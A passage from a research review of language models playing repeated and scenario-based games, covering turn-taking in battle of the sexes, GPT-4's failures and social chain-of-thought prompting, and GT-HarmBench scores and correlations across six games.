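| Both follow the equilibrium in which they randomise | 48% | 4.1 | 4.1 |
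| Both always choose their own favourite | 0% | 0 | 0 |

In the randomised equilibrium, each player chooses its favourite option with probability 10/17 (about 59%), so the other expects 70/17 points (about 4.1) from either option. The two match with probability 2 × 10/17 × 7/17, or about 48%. Both would earn slightly more on average if each tossed a separate coin.

Taking turns divides the points equally but doesn't raise the total, which is 17 in any matched round. It is also stable, even in the last round, because a player who breaks the pattern gets 0 in that round instead of 7 or 10. A selfish player has no reason to stop alternating unless it hopes that insisting on its preferred option will make its partner accept 7 points in every later round.

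The hard part of taking turns is getting started, because two players who both alternate but begin on different options will never match. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, the study from the previous section, Akata and colleagues wrote a program that alternated, starting with its partner's favourite option. When it played a copy of itself, the two mismatched in all ten rounds.

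People often learn to take turns, as pairs did in several earlier experiments that Akata and colleagues cite. *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, in which Robert Hawkins and Robert Goldstone had pairs play battle of the exes, a game where the players want to avoid each other. If they choose different options, one gets 3 points and the other gets 2. If they choose the same option, both get nothing. Swapping the labels on one player's options turns this into battle of the sexes. Some pairs came close to perfect alternation, and turn-taking was much more common when the players could watch each other move towards an option before committing. Language models usually play the harder version, in which both players choose at once.

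### GPT-4 and the alternating partner

Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten rounds with each of three programs. One always chose GPT-4's preferred option, one always chose its own, and one alternated between the two. They also tested a version of GPT-4 that had to predict its partner's move before choosing. The points below follow from the rates they report for GPT-4 as first player.

| Partner | GPT-4: rounds matched | GPT-4: points | Predicting first: rounds matched | Predicting first: points | Best possible |
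|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses GPT-4's favourite | 10 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Always chooses its own favourite | 6 | 42 | 9 | 63 | 70 |
| Alternates | 5 | 50 | 8 | 71 | 85 |

With the alternating partner, GPT-4 chose its own favourite in all ten rounds. It scored 35 points fewer than it would have by following the pattern, so selfishness can't explain its choices. By contrast, its refusal to forgive in the prisoner's dilemma could be defended as the most profitable reply to its partner.

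GPT-4 gave way in six rounds out of ten to a partner that never switched options. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the finding as GPT-4 choosing its preferred option on every round, which is true of its game with the alternating program but not of this one. GPT-4 may have been waiting for its partner to concede, which an alternating partner seems to do every second round.

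How often GPT-4 gave way also varied for no obvious reason. As second player, it never matched the choice of a program that always picked the first player's favourite. The older model davinci-003 made the same choices as first player, yet GPT-4 matched it in six rounds. Each rate appears to come from a single ten-round game, so small differences between partners mean little.

The failure to alternate is better established because the researchers repeated that test with the same changes to the options, letters and units as in the prisoner's dilemma, and GPT-4 matched the other player in exactly half the rounds every time. It also failed to alternate when they described the game as a cooking competition or a joint project. When they gradually changed the payoffs to make the other option better for GPT-4, it switched from always choosing the first option to always choosing the second.

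### Predicting the partner and then choosing

Akata and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 had missed the pattern by asking it to predict its partner's next move. It predicted the alternation correctly from round five onwards as a player, and from round three when it read the same history as an outside observer. GPT-4 could therefore predict its partner's moves well before the end of the game, but it did not act on those predictions when choosing its own moves.

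The researchers then had GPT-4 make this prediction in every round before choosing its move, a method they call "social chain-of-thought" prompting. GPT-4 began alternating in round five, and its score against the alternating program rose from 50 to 71.

The answer format may explain much of the original failure. GPT-4 replied with a single letter, which left it no room to work out its partner's next move and then find the best response. If this is right, the test mostly measured how GPT-4 plays without reasoning first. Two of the three small models on the Barcelona grid had a similar problem.

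Asking for predictions helped GPT-4 follow a partner that was already alternating, but the improvement was uneven. As second player, GPT-4 with social chain-of-thought matched the alternating program in three rounds out of ten, compared with five without the prompt. When two copies of the prompted GPT-4 played each other, they didn't take turns. Both chose the first player's favourite in every round, so one earned 100 points and the other 70.

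Players who predict only the next move and respond to it have no reason to start taking turns. If both chose the first player's favourite last round, each predicts that the other will do so again, and the best reply is to choose it again too. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves more generally that, under certain assumptions, such players will eventually settle close to an equilibrium of the one-shot game. To reach a particular pattern across rounds, they generally need to think further ahead.

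### People as partners

Akata and colleagues also tested the two versions of GPT-4 with 195 people recruited through the online platform Prolific. Each person played ten rounds of battle of the sexes and ten of the prisoner's dilemma, in random order. Some played against plain GPT-4 in both games, and the others played against GPT-4 with social chain-of-thought in both. The researchers told participants that their partner might be a person or an artificial agent, but it was always GPT-4. Participants earned a small bonus for each point.

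| | Battle of the sexes | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| People's average score | Higher with social chain-of-thought (by 0.74, 95% interval 0.32 to 1.15) | No clear difference (0.10, −0.31 to 0.51) |
| Success as a pair | More matching | Slightly more mutual cooperation |

The score differences are apparently in points per round. People who played the prompted version were also more likely to think their partner was human.

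The same change to the prompt improved results in both games but raised people's scores only in battle of the sexes. This makes sense because a better prediction helps more when the aim is to match the other player than when one action is dominant.

The experiment doesn't show that people and GPT-4 took turns. They would also have matched more often, and people would have scored higher, if the prompted GPT-4 had given way sooner. It did give way sooner with the program that always chose its own favourite, matching in nine rounds instead of six. A person who kept choosing their own favourite with such a partner could have earned close to 10 points a round.

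In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) used these people's choices to test how well language models predict human play. They compared 120 pairs of models, each with a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and an aligned version of it, trained further to give answers that people approve of. For each of the 3,900 choices in the two games, they showed a model the history and recorded the probability it gave to each option.

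The base model's predictions correlated better with the human choices than the aligned model's in 81 of the 94 usable comparisons. In one-shot games, however, the aligned model did better in 57 of 71 comparisons, and in most comparisons for each of the 12 types of game, including chicken, the stag hunt and the "hero" form of battle of the sexes. Shapira and colleagues suggest that alignment training moves a model towards textbook play, which describes people fairly well in a single round but poorly once they start reacting to each other.

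This could help explain why an assistant such as GPT-4 fails to adopt a human convention that is surely in its training data. The evidence is indirect, though, because predicting a person's move is a different task from choosing one's own. The 81 wins also combine battle of the sexes with the prisoner's dilemma, and the people were playing GPT-4, so their choices partly reflect their reactions to a partner that often didn't adapt.

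### Telling turn-taking from matching

Two players who always choose the option one of them prefers will match as often as two who take turns. Papadopoulos and colleagues argue that the usual scores for efficiency and fairness can't reliably distinguish such patterns, because they are based on total payoffs or wins over the whole game, not the order in which they occur. One common fairness score divides the fewest wins by the most wins, counting only players who have won at least once. If one player wins every round, only that player is counted, so the score is a perfect 1.

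They define perfect alternation as each of n players getting the best outcome exactly once in every run of n consecutive rounds. For two players, this means checking every pair of neighbouring rounds, and a ten-round game has nine such pairs. The table shows the results of this check for several ways of playing battle of the sexes, with GPT-4 as first player where it appears.

| Ten rounds of play | Rounds matched | Points (first, second) | Neighbouring rounds with one turn each |
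|---|---|---|---|
| Strict turns | 10 | 85, 85 | 9 of 9 |
| Five rounds on one favourite, then five on the other | 10 | 85, 85 | 1 of 9 |
| Two copies of GPT-4, both predicting first | 10 | 100, 70 | 0 of 9 |
| GPT-4 predicting first, with the alternating program | 8 | 71, 65 | 5 of 9 |
| GPT-4, with the alternating program | 5 | 50, 35 | 0 of 9 |
| Two coin-tossers, on average | 5 | 42.5, 42.5 | 1.1 of 9 |

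The matching rate is the same in the first three rows. The players' points differ in the third row but are the same for strict turns and two long blocks. The choice between those two patterns matters if the game might stop early, because under strict turns neither player is ever more than 3 points ahead, whereas with blocks of five one player gets 15 points ahead before the other catches up.

Papadopoulos and colleagues developed several graded versions of this measure and tested them on simple programs that learn by trial and error. Groups of two to ten programs competed repeatedly for a single prize. They often split the rewards very evenly, with a fairness score above 0.9, but on the main alternation measure they scored 34% to 74% below players who moved at random. The researchers did not test language models, but their result shows that a high fairness score is poor evidence of turn-taking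 unless one also knows what random play would score.

### Models from 2024 and 2025

The 2023 preprint of *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* reported that GPT-4 failed to alternate, so the finding is more than three years old. Later models have done better at matching, though not all of them.

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRGAME*, tested four models in February 2025 with the same payoffs and the same number of rounds. Each model played copies of itself in five languages. The researchers described each agent as either cooperative or selfish and told only some of the agents how many rounds there would be. Averaged over all these conditions, the results were:

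| Model | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mostly matched | Almost always matched |
| GPT-4o | Mostly mismatched | Moderately well matched |
| Mistral Large | Mostly mismatched | Somewhat mismatched |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Mostly mismatched | Still largely mismatched |

(The researchers call the OpenAI model GPT-4o, but their list of versions gives only "gpt-4", so it may be closer to the model in the earlier study than its name suggests.)

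All four models matched more often as the game went on. By early 2025 at least one model, Claude, could coordinate reliably in this game without being prompted to predict its partner. Llama 3.1 405B did worst of the four despite having 405 billion parameters, so a larger model was not necessarily better at coordinating.

Selfish agents matched much less often, as expected when both insist on their own favourite. A selfish agent and a cooperative one should in principle match easily because the cooperative one gives way, but the selfish agent would then be dominating rather than taking turns.

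Buscemi and colleagues measured only whether the two agents chose the same option, not whose favourite it was. Claude's near-perfect score could therefore mean that the agents took strict turns, that one agent got its favourite every time, or anything in between. The researchers' software records every move, so the existing data would be enough to find out.

Two models improved less at battle of the sexes when they could exchange messages before each round, even though a player could use a message to propose taking turns, and neither player gains by breaking that agreement once both accept it. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, by Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), tested GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick with and without these messages. Without messages, GPT-4o went from almost complete mismatch to moderate matching over ten rounds. With them, it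 improved only slightly and did worse overall. Llama 4 Maverick improved modestly without messages and got slightly worse with them.

In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, messages helped Llama 4 Maverick to keep cooperating, even though they hurt its results in battle of the sexes. The researchers acknowledge that the battle of the sexes results are fairly noisy. They also varied by language, and in Vietnamese the model did as well or better with messages. The study does not establish what went wrong in the conversations. For instance, both agents might have offered to give way, which would lead to a mismatch just as if both had insisted.

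### Switching without taking turns

Some models alternate for reasons unrelated to fairness. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, chicken, the stag hunt and harmony. Without messages, Qwen 2.5 7B changed its action after every round in 91.5% of its games, and IBM's Granite 3.3 8B did so in 83.2%.

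In chicken, players take turns by making opposite choices and then swapping. With the payoffs used here (5, 3, 1 and 0), this earns each player an average of 3 points a round, the same as if both always swerved. But most of the models switched in step with each other, both swerving in one round and both driving on in the next, which earns each player an average of only 1.5 points a round. Among the pairs in which both models switched every round, only 11.8% of the Qwen pairs and 20.3% of the Granite pairs took turns.

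The switching looks like a habit, because it also occurred in the harmony game, where cooperating is always better. When copies of Qwen played each other, both switched every round in 591 of 600 harmony games.

In battle of the sexes, the same habit of switching options every round could pass for perfect cooperation. Two players who do this will take turns if they start on the same option, but will never match if they start on different ones. A researcher who saw only the successful games might credit the models with a sense of fairness. Testing the same models in the harmony game would reveal the mistake, which is a good reason to judge turn-taking in one game alongside behaviour in others.

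Messages reduced switching from 64% of possible occasions to 19%, on average across the four models and four games. In those games, the models mostly settled on mutual cooperation, and their scores rose. In battle of the sexes, sticking to one action helps only if the two players have already matched. This might partly explain why messages did not help GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, though neither model was in this study.

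### Reasoning models in 2026

No published test seems to measure whether 2026 reasoning models take turns in battle of the sexes unprompted. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer, so they might take turns without the social chain-of-thought prompting that got GPT-4 to do so. Two studies from 2026 are relevant, but neither settles the question.

Kang had pairs of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small reasoning model, play battle of the sexes for at least 200 rounds. The model chose in one of three ways:

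- It answered directly, with its usual reasoning switched off.
- It predicted the partner's next move and then chose.
- It guessed the partner's overall strategy, simulated how several plans of its own would turn out against that strategy, and picked the best.

By rounds 190 to 200, pairs using any of these methods matched every time. This is a clear improvement on GPT-4, although the game was also much longer. Kang's measure counts a match on either option as a success, so it can't distinguish turn-taking from one player always getting its preferred option.

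In a second experiment, Kang described a cooperative pattern in the prompt and told each player to expect its partner to follow it. Pairs that planned ahead followed the pattern in 100% of the late rounds, and pairs using the other two methods followed it in 0%. Kang lists both taking turns and staying on one option as cooperative equilibria of this game. If the prompt described taking turns, pairs stuck on one option would still have matched the pattern about half the time, so getting stuck is unlikely to explain the 0%. The 100% shows only that the model could carry out a plan it had been given, which is easier than arriving at one with a partner.

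The other study looks at how a reasoning model arrives at its move, though only in the prisoner's dilemma. Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, stopped a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model after each sentence of its reasoning and checked its belief about its partner and its own likely move. The belief generally settled before the choice, even though the model wasn't asked to predict first. Against a partner that always cooperated, the belief was typically fixed 40% of the way through the reasoning, while the choice stayed open almost to the end.

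The model's predictions were often wrong when its partner's behaviour was harder to read. Against a tit-for-tat partner, it ended almost half its rounds with the wrong idea of the partner's strategy. In 94.6% of those rounds, it had identified the right strategy earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned it. It also became more confident as the game went on, whether or not it was right. An alternating partner is probably easier to recognise than one playing tit for tat, since its moves don't depend on the model's own. But two reasoning models that have yet to agree on a pattern would each be trying to predict a partner whose strategy is still changing.

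## High-stakes scenarios built on six games

Most of the experiments described so far gave models bare payoffs or payoffs with a short cover story. People who ask a language model for advice are more likely to describe a situation and leave the model to work out what each side stands to gain. *GT-HarmBench*, the source of the first section's comparison of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, contains 1,535 such situations, each based on one of six games. Cobben and colleagues tested 15 models, released in 2024 and 2025, on every situation, so the scores show whether the models that do well in one game also do well in another.

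### Writing and checking the scenarios

The researchers started from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of ways in which AI might cause harm. They used GPT-5.1 to identify which of its 1,612 entries involved several parties making strategic choices. The model selected 604 and listed the games that could represent each risk, three on average, which produced 1,816 pairs of a risk and a game.

For each pair, GPT-5.1 wrote two first-person stories about the same situation, one from each side, each about 310 words long. It also assigned payoffs to the four outcomes, and the researchers used these payoffs for scoring. The stories contain no game-theoretic terms, and in the main test the models saw only the stories.

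In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must choose between verifiable limits on autonomous strike drones and rapid deployment, while a rival state makes the same choice. Deploying alone brings a decisive military advantage, and accepting limits alone is the worst result. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast chose deployment, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits. In one coordination scenario, two hospitals choose between data standards, Alpha and Beta, which are equally good as long as both hospitals pick the same one.

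GPT-5.1 also graded the scenarios for realism and for fit with the intended game. Cobben and colleagues kept those that scored at least 8 out of 10 on both, about 85% of the total. The pass rate was 98% for prisoner's dilemmas and chicken games but only 65% for stag hunts.

A program then confirmed that the payoffs were in the right order in 1,530 of the 1,535 scenarios. The models never saw those payoffs and had to infer the game from the story, so this check is limited evidence that the stories conveyed the intended games. Two members of the team sorted 30 of the stories into the six games without seeing the numbers, and they agreed on 26. When the researchers asked the models to identify the games, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash were right at least 95% of the time, so at least the better models seem to have recognized what kind of situation they were in.

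### One model on both sides

Each model read one side's story in one conversation and the other side's story in another. Its two answers together determined the outcome. The models were not told who was deciding for the other side, so they did not know that they were in effect playing themselves. They also recommended actions to a minister or an executive, which may differ from what they would do if they were acting for themselves.

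The main score is welfare accuracy, the share of scenarios in which the two answers produce the largest total payoff. The table lists it for eight of the models. The last column gives equal weight to the five games shown. It leaves out harmony because nearly every model scored 100% on that game, which Cobben and colleagues call "No Conflict" and include as a check. That column and the bottom row were calculated for this report from the published figures.

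| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt | Battle of the sexes | Coordination | All scenarios | Five games equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 92% | 70% | 68% | 91% | 87% | 84% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 87% | 84% | 44% | 78% | 81% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 90% | 72% | 66% | 92% | 79% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 31% | 40% | 81% | 63% | 60% |
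| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 92% | 85% | 57% | 89% | 63% | 68% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27% | 36% | 85% | 40% | 67% | 48% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 87% | 26% | 50% | 85% | 46% | 51% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 20% | 50% | 88% | 35% | 43% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 77% | 57% | 47% | 80% | 61% | 62% |
| Two coin-tossers | 25% | About 43% | 25% | 50% | 50% | 35% | 39% |

The bottom row matters because chance alone produces the best outcome more often in some games than in others. One of the four outcomes is best in the prisoner's dilemma and two are in battle of the sexes, so the same average of 47% is well above chance in the first game and slightly below it in the second. Grok's overall score equals that of two players choosing at random, but its choices are far from random. It almost never reaches mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and it matches itself in 88% of the coordination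 scenarios.

Welfare accuracy is also stricter than a cooperation rate. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average model recommended cooperation to both sides in 47% of scenarios and defection to both in 32%. In most of the remaining fifth, it recommended cooperation to one side and defection to the other. That works out to a cooperation rate of about 58% across individual recommendations.

The chicken scores depend partly on the exact payoffs GPT-5.1 wrote. Mutual swerving has the largest total payoff in 61% of the chicken scenarios and ties with a one-sided concession in another 33%. In the other 6%, the one-sided concession has the larger total. To measure the effect, Cobben and colleagues repeatedly replaced the payoffs with random ones ranked in the same order and rescored the same choices. Overall accuracy fell by 8 points on average, and all of the fall came from chicken. Since chicken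 makes up a quarter of the scenarios, its score must have fallen by about 32 points. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

Chance variation in the models' answers is a much smaller problem. When the researchers ran 13 of the models five times on 278 of the scenarios, on average 92% of the runs gave the most common result for their scenario. An automated judge found signs that a model suspected a test in only 9 of 2,666 samples of written reasoning, though a model could suspect one without writing it down.

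### Equal averages, opposite behaviour

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each reach the best outcome in about 63% of all scenarios, although one does better in the prisoner's dilemma and the other in the stag hunt. They are almost equally good at chicken.

Cobben and colleagues also report how often each model reached a Nash equilibrium, from which one can work out how the two models failed. In the stag hunt, GPT-5.2 told both sides to play safe in about 42% of scenarios and gave them different advice in 27%. Gemini's figures were 3% and 12%. In the prisoner's dilemma, Gemini told both sides to defect in 53% of scenarios, and GPT-5.2 did so in 21%.

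In the terms of the second section, GPT-5.2 behaves like a player with some concern for its partner but little confidence in it, and Gemini behaves like a player with some confidence but little concern. Their chicken scores fit this description less well. A confident, self-interested driver should drive on, but in 95% of scenarios Gemini's advice was for both drivers to swerve. This may be because the crash is bad enough that even a confident driver does best to swerve. At least one payoff is negative in every chicken scenario, and the instructions to GPT-5.1 described mutual aggression as disastrous.

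Qwen3 8B and DeepSeek V3.2 differ even more clearly, despite similar overall scores of 48% and 46%. Qwen mostly hunts stag and often drives on in chicken, where about four in ten of its games end in a crash. DeepSeek mostly swerves in chicken, and its stag hunts seldom end with both hunters going for the stag. Both models do badly in the prisoner's dilemma. Their profiles are close to those of the optimists and pessimists, respectively, at the Barcelona fair.

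The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperate for different reasons in different games. Cobben and colleagues had GPT-4o mini label 12,280 pieces of reasoning from four models. Reasoning about avoiding catastrophe was most common in chicken, and reasoning about the greatest total benefit in the prisoner's dilemma. Across all the games, models justified a choice by their own side's payoff 17 percentage points less often when the outcome was the best one. Two human experts who labelled 60 of the samples found differences in the same directions. The written reasoning may not be what produced the choices, but it fits the scores, since a model that swerves to avoid a terrible crash has no similar reason to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

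### Does one game predict another?

With 15 models and five games, one can test the prediction from the second section that the prisoner's dilemma should correlate with both the stag hunt and chicken (at about 0.71 in the idealised version), and that those two should hardly correlate with each other. Cobben and colleagues mention only that models which defect in the prisoner's dilemma tend to defect in chicken as well. The following Pearson correlations are calculated here from their welfare scores:

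| | Chicken | Stag hunt | Battle of the sexes | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Chicken | | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Stag hunt | | | 0.05 | −0.11 |
| Battle of the sexes | | | | 0.66 |

The correlations among the first three games follow the predicted pattern but are somewhat weaker than the idealised ones. Counting only mutual swerving as success in chicken avoids the problem of tied payoffs and gives almost the same correlations (0.49 with the prisoner's dilemma and 0.08 with the stag hunt).

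The prisoner's dilemma scores account for 29% of the variation in the stag hunt scores and 24% of the variation in the chicken scores. This makes the models about as consistent as people, judging by the noise-corrected correlations of 0.50 to 0.57 in the third section. The corrected correlations are a fairer comparison because each model's score averages over hundreds of scenarios. But the human correlations come mostly from games in which a player gives something up to help, so the match may be a coincidence.

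These results come from only 15 models, so the correlations are imprecise. The 95% interval for the correlation between the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt is 0.03 to 0.82. For the prisoner's dilemma and chicken it is −0.03 to 0.80, and for the stag hunt and chicken it is −0.47 to 0.56. The last interval includes the zero correlation that the theory predicts, but also the sizeable positive correlation one would expect if models differed mainly in a general willingness to cooperate. The intervals are also too narrow because they treat the models as unrelated, although five come from OpenAI and two each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba.

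Chicken's correlations depend especially heavily on the few models that do badly, because nine of the models score between 87% and 92%. Without Alibaba's two Qwen models, the correlation between the stag hunt and chicken rises from 0.06 to 0.28, the one between the prisoner's dilemma and chicken falls from 0.49 to 0.40, and the one between chicken and coordination disappears. The result for the stag hunt and chicken is therefore compatible with the theory but only weakly supports it.

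A firmer finding is that prisoner's dilemma scores barely predict how well a model matches in the coordination scenarios. Grok and Gemini 3 Pro reach mutual cooperation in less than 10% of the prisoner's dilemmas but match in about 90% of the coordination scenarios, whereas GPT-4o reaches mutual cooperation in 79% and matches in only 66%.

The two matching games do go together. Their correlation of 0.66 has an interval of 0.23 to 0.88 and stays at about 0.55 without the Qwen models. Both games reward finding a focal point, meaning an option that stands out enough for each side to expect the other to choose it. In the hospital scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose Alpha because it came first in the alphabet and in the text, and reasoned that the other hospital would do likewise. (The next section looks at what happens when the order of the options changes.)

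Matching is harder in battle of the sexes. If both sides independently choose their own favourite with the same fixed probability, they match at most half the time. The two Claude models match in about two-thirds of the scenarios, so something in the stories must lead both sides to the same option. Matching this way requires some skill at guessing what stands out to the other side, but not necessarily any generosity.

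### Who ranks higher depends on the weights

Llama 3.3 70B has a higher overall score than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 81% to 79%, but Claude leads 79% to 75% if the five games count equally. Llama does better in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, and Claude does better in the other three games.

The overall score weights each game by its number of scenarios. The prisoner's dilemma makes up 32% of them, chicken 25%, the stag hunt 21%, coordination 12%, battle of the sexes 9% and harmony 2%. Those shares reflect how many catalogue entries GPT-5.1 matched to each game and how many of the resulting stories passed its checks, not a judgment about which games matter most. If the stag hunts had passed as often as the prisoner's dilemmas, there would be about 474 of them instead of 317.

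Equal weights are not neutral either, because they give two-fifths of the total weight to games that reward matching, which has little to do with the prisoner's dilemma. A company choosing a model to negotiate over shared standards might give those two games nearly all the weight. If it wanted advice in an arms race, it would care more about the prisoner's dilemma and chicken.

A high average also doesn't show that a model understands the games. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model in the test, identified the right game only 11% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random among the six. Yet it scored 77% in the prisoner's dilemma and 79% in the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemmas that Cobben and colleagues print as examples, the cooperative action has a responsible-sounding name, such as "restrict", "enforce" or "delay". A model could do well in such scenarios by choosing whichever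 option sounds more responsible, without considering the other side.

### Mixed pairs

Because the prompts contain no information about the partner, a model's answer would be the same whoever was on the other side. The researchers could therefore work out the results of cross-play, in which two different models take the two sides, by combining answers they already had. Average accuracy falls from 63% in self-play to 57% in cross-play. (The first figure is slightly higher than the one in the table because it leaves out answers that could not be read.)

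The change differs a good deal between games:

| Game | Change from self-play to cross-play |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −13 points |
| Coordination | −8 points |
| Stag hunt | −7 points |
| Chicken | −1 point |
| Battle of the sexes | +6 points |

Scores in battle of the sexes improve when different models are paired, because two copies of the same model often each choose the option that favours themselves, and a different partner is more likely to choose the option that favours the other player. GPT-5.2 gains 22 points over its self-play score of 40%, so that score is partly a result of pairing it with itself.

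Cooperative models lose the most when they play other models instead of copies of themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 falls by 44 points in the prisoner's dilemma, and across all the models the self-play score correlates at −0.98 with the change in cross-play. This is mostly arithmetic, because a model that nearly always cooperates reaches mutual cooperation nearly every time with a copy of itself, but with another model only as often as that model cooperates. Claude Opus 4.5 is still the best partner for 12 of the 15 models, and Grok is the worst for 14.

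GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash differ less with other partners, but they still differ. GPT-5.2 reaches the best outcome in about 43% of prisoner's dilemmas and 36% of stag hunts, while Gemini reaches it in about 23% of prisoner's dilemmas and 63% of stag hunts.

### An assurance that causes crashes

Cobben and colleagues also tried to improve the outcomes by adding a sentence or two to the story. They tested five additions on eight of the models:

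- a message in which the other side states what it intends to do
- a contract that commits the other side to an action
- a recommendation from a trusted mediator
- an agreement that penalises either side for departing from an action
- an offer of payment for choosing an action

In each case the action was the one that leads to the best outcome, meaning the outcome with the highest product of the two payoffs. All five additions raised welfare accuracy from its 59% baseline, by between 13 points (contracts) and 18 points (the mediator). Grok gained 30 points on average and Llama 3.2 3B gained 1. The mediator's success is not very surprising, because the mediator tells the model which action to take.

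In chicken, by contrast, messages raised the share of games that ended in a crash from 6% to 26%, and contracts raised it to 38%. Both additions assure a player that the other side will cooperate, which is a reason to cooperate in the stag hunt but to drive on in chicken. Since both drivers received the same assurance, many pairs crashed. Averaged over all six games, both additions would look like improvements.

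The 38% result is weak evidence about real contracts. The prompt told each model that the other had signed a binding agreement but didn't mention any commitment of its own, so each could believe that the other had to swerve while it was free to drive on. An enforced contract would have made at least one driver swerve, preventing a crash. The result does show that models respond strongly to what they believe about the other side, and that the same belief helps in one game and does harm in another.

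The effect of information about similarity also varies by game. Kundu and colleagues found that it mattered in the stag hunt and chicken mainly when similarity was low, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma high similarity made most models cooperate. They propose a definition of equilibrium for similar players that helps explain the difference. Under this definition, a player considering a change of strategy assumes that the partner will make the same change with probability b and otherwise keep its current strategy.

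In their prisoner's dilemma, two defectors get 1 point each. A defector who switches to cooperating gets 2 points if the partner switches too, which happens with probability b, and 0 if not, so the expected score is 2b. Switching therefore raises the expected score once b exceeds one half, and the equilibrium jumps from full defection to full cooperation. In the stag hunt, hunting stag together is an equilibrium even when b is zero, so it doesn't require greater similarity.

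In their version of chicken, the definition implies that each player drives on with probability (1 − b)/(10 + 10b). At equilibrium, unrelated players therefore swerve 90% of the time, players with b = 1/2 about 97% of the time, and exact copies 100% of the time. Similarity can raise cooperation by at most 10 percentage points in chicken, compared with 100 in the prisoner's dilemma.

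## The search for a common factor in larger test batteries

A model with a general disposition to cooperate should cooperate more than other models across many games. Researchers use factor analysis to look for such a disposition in people, in the form of a common factor behind their choices in several games (see the third section). In language models, the evidence would be that cooperation rates in the different games all correlate positively, and that a single weighted average of those rates, the first principal component, captures most of the differences between models.

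A large first component isn't enough without the correlations, as two invented examples show:

| | Prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma and chicken | Stag hunt and chicken | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One common factor | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 67% | 17% |
| Two unrelated traits | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 67% | 33% |

The second row is the idealised case from the second section, where the two traits are concern for the partner and optimism. The first component is as large as in the first row, yet a model's behaviour in the stag hunt does not predict its behaviour in chicken. The scenario scores in the previous section are closer to this case, with components of 59% and 31% for the same three games.

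### Thirty-eight games

Felipe Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* describes one of the largest batteries so far. It tests 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, with 51,906 trials in total. Each trial is a complete game, usually of ten rounds.

Affonso used two designs. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played every game against each other, against copies of themselves and against fixed programs such as tit for tat, with five trials per pairing. Nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, played only against the fixed programs, with one trial per pairing. These nine account for less than 8% of the trials.

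Average cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, while coordination rates ranged only from 0.62 to 0.85. Affonso concludes that models have converged on coordination and competition but differ 48-fold in cooperation. That ratio is large mainly because the lowest rate is close to zero. The same two models' defection rates, 98.5% and 28.5%, differ 3.5-fold.

The standard deviation is a fairer comparison. The published figures imply a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points for cooperation and 4 or 5 for coordination. Models therefore differ much more on the cooperation score than on the coordination score, but this could be partly due to which games go into each score.

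### What the cooperation rate averages

The cooperation rate covers ten games. Four are prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, and three are public goods games. In the diner's dilemma, people who will split the bill each choose a cheap or an expensive dish, and with two diners this is another prisoner's dilemma. In these eight games, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff in the round. A high average across them is evidence of a consistent willingness to accept that loss, similar to the human evidence in the third section. That average doesn't cover the stag hunt or chicken.

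The other two games fit less well. In the commons dilemma, each player harvests up to 50 units and keeps them unless the combined harvest exceeds 70, in which case everyone gets nothing. For two players, any pair of harvests adding up to exactly 70 is an equilibrium and gives the largest total payoff, so harvesting less than 70 in total helps nobody. These are essentially the rules of the Nash demand game, which Affonso classifies as negotiation. In the El Farol bar game, going to the bar is worthwhile only if fewer than 60% of people go, which makes the two-player version closer to chicken than to the prisoner's dilemma.

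Constant cooperation isn't always best for the pair, even in the prisoner's dilemmas. The harshest version has T = 7, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, so it fails the condition 2R > T + S from the first section. Two players who took turns defecting would each average 3.5 points a round, more than the 3 they would get by always cooperating, but their cooperation rate would be only 50%.

The supplement gives each model's average cooperation rate but no rates for individual games, though it does describe how the rates are spread across the ten games. The frontier Claude models' rates vary widely from game to game, while those of constant defectors such as GPT-5 Nano stay close to zero. A low average therefore predicts what a model will do in a particular game better than a high average does.

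Differences between partners also affect the averages. Most of the models return cooperation and punish defection, so their cooperation rates rise when their partners cooperate more. Affonso reports how often each model cooperated after its partner had cooperated and after its partner had defected. From these figures one can estimate the rate each model would have had if its partners had cooperated half the time:

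| Model | Partners | Cooperation rate | How often partners had cooperated | Estimated rate with partners at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Programs only | 72% | 72% | 49% |
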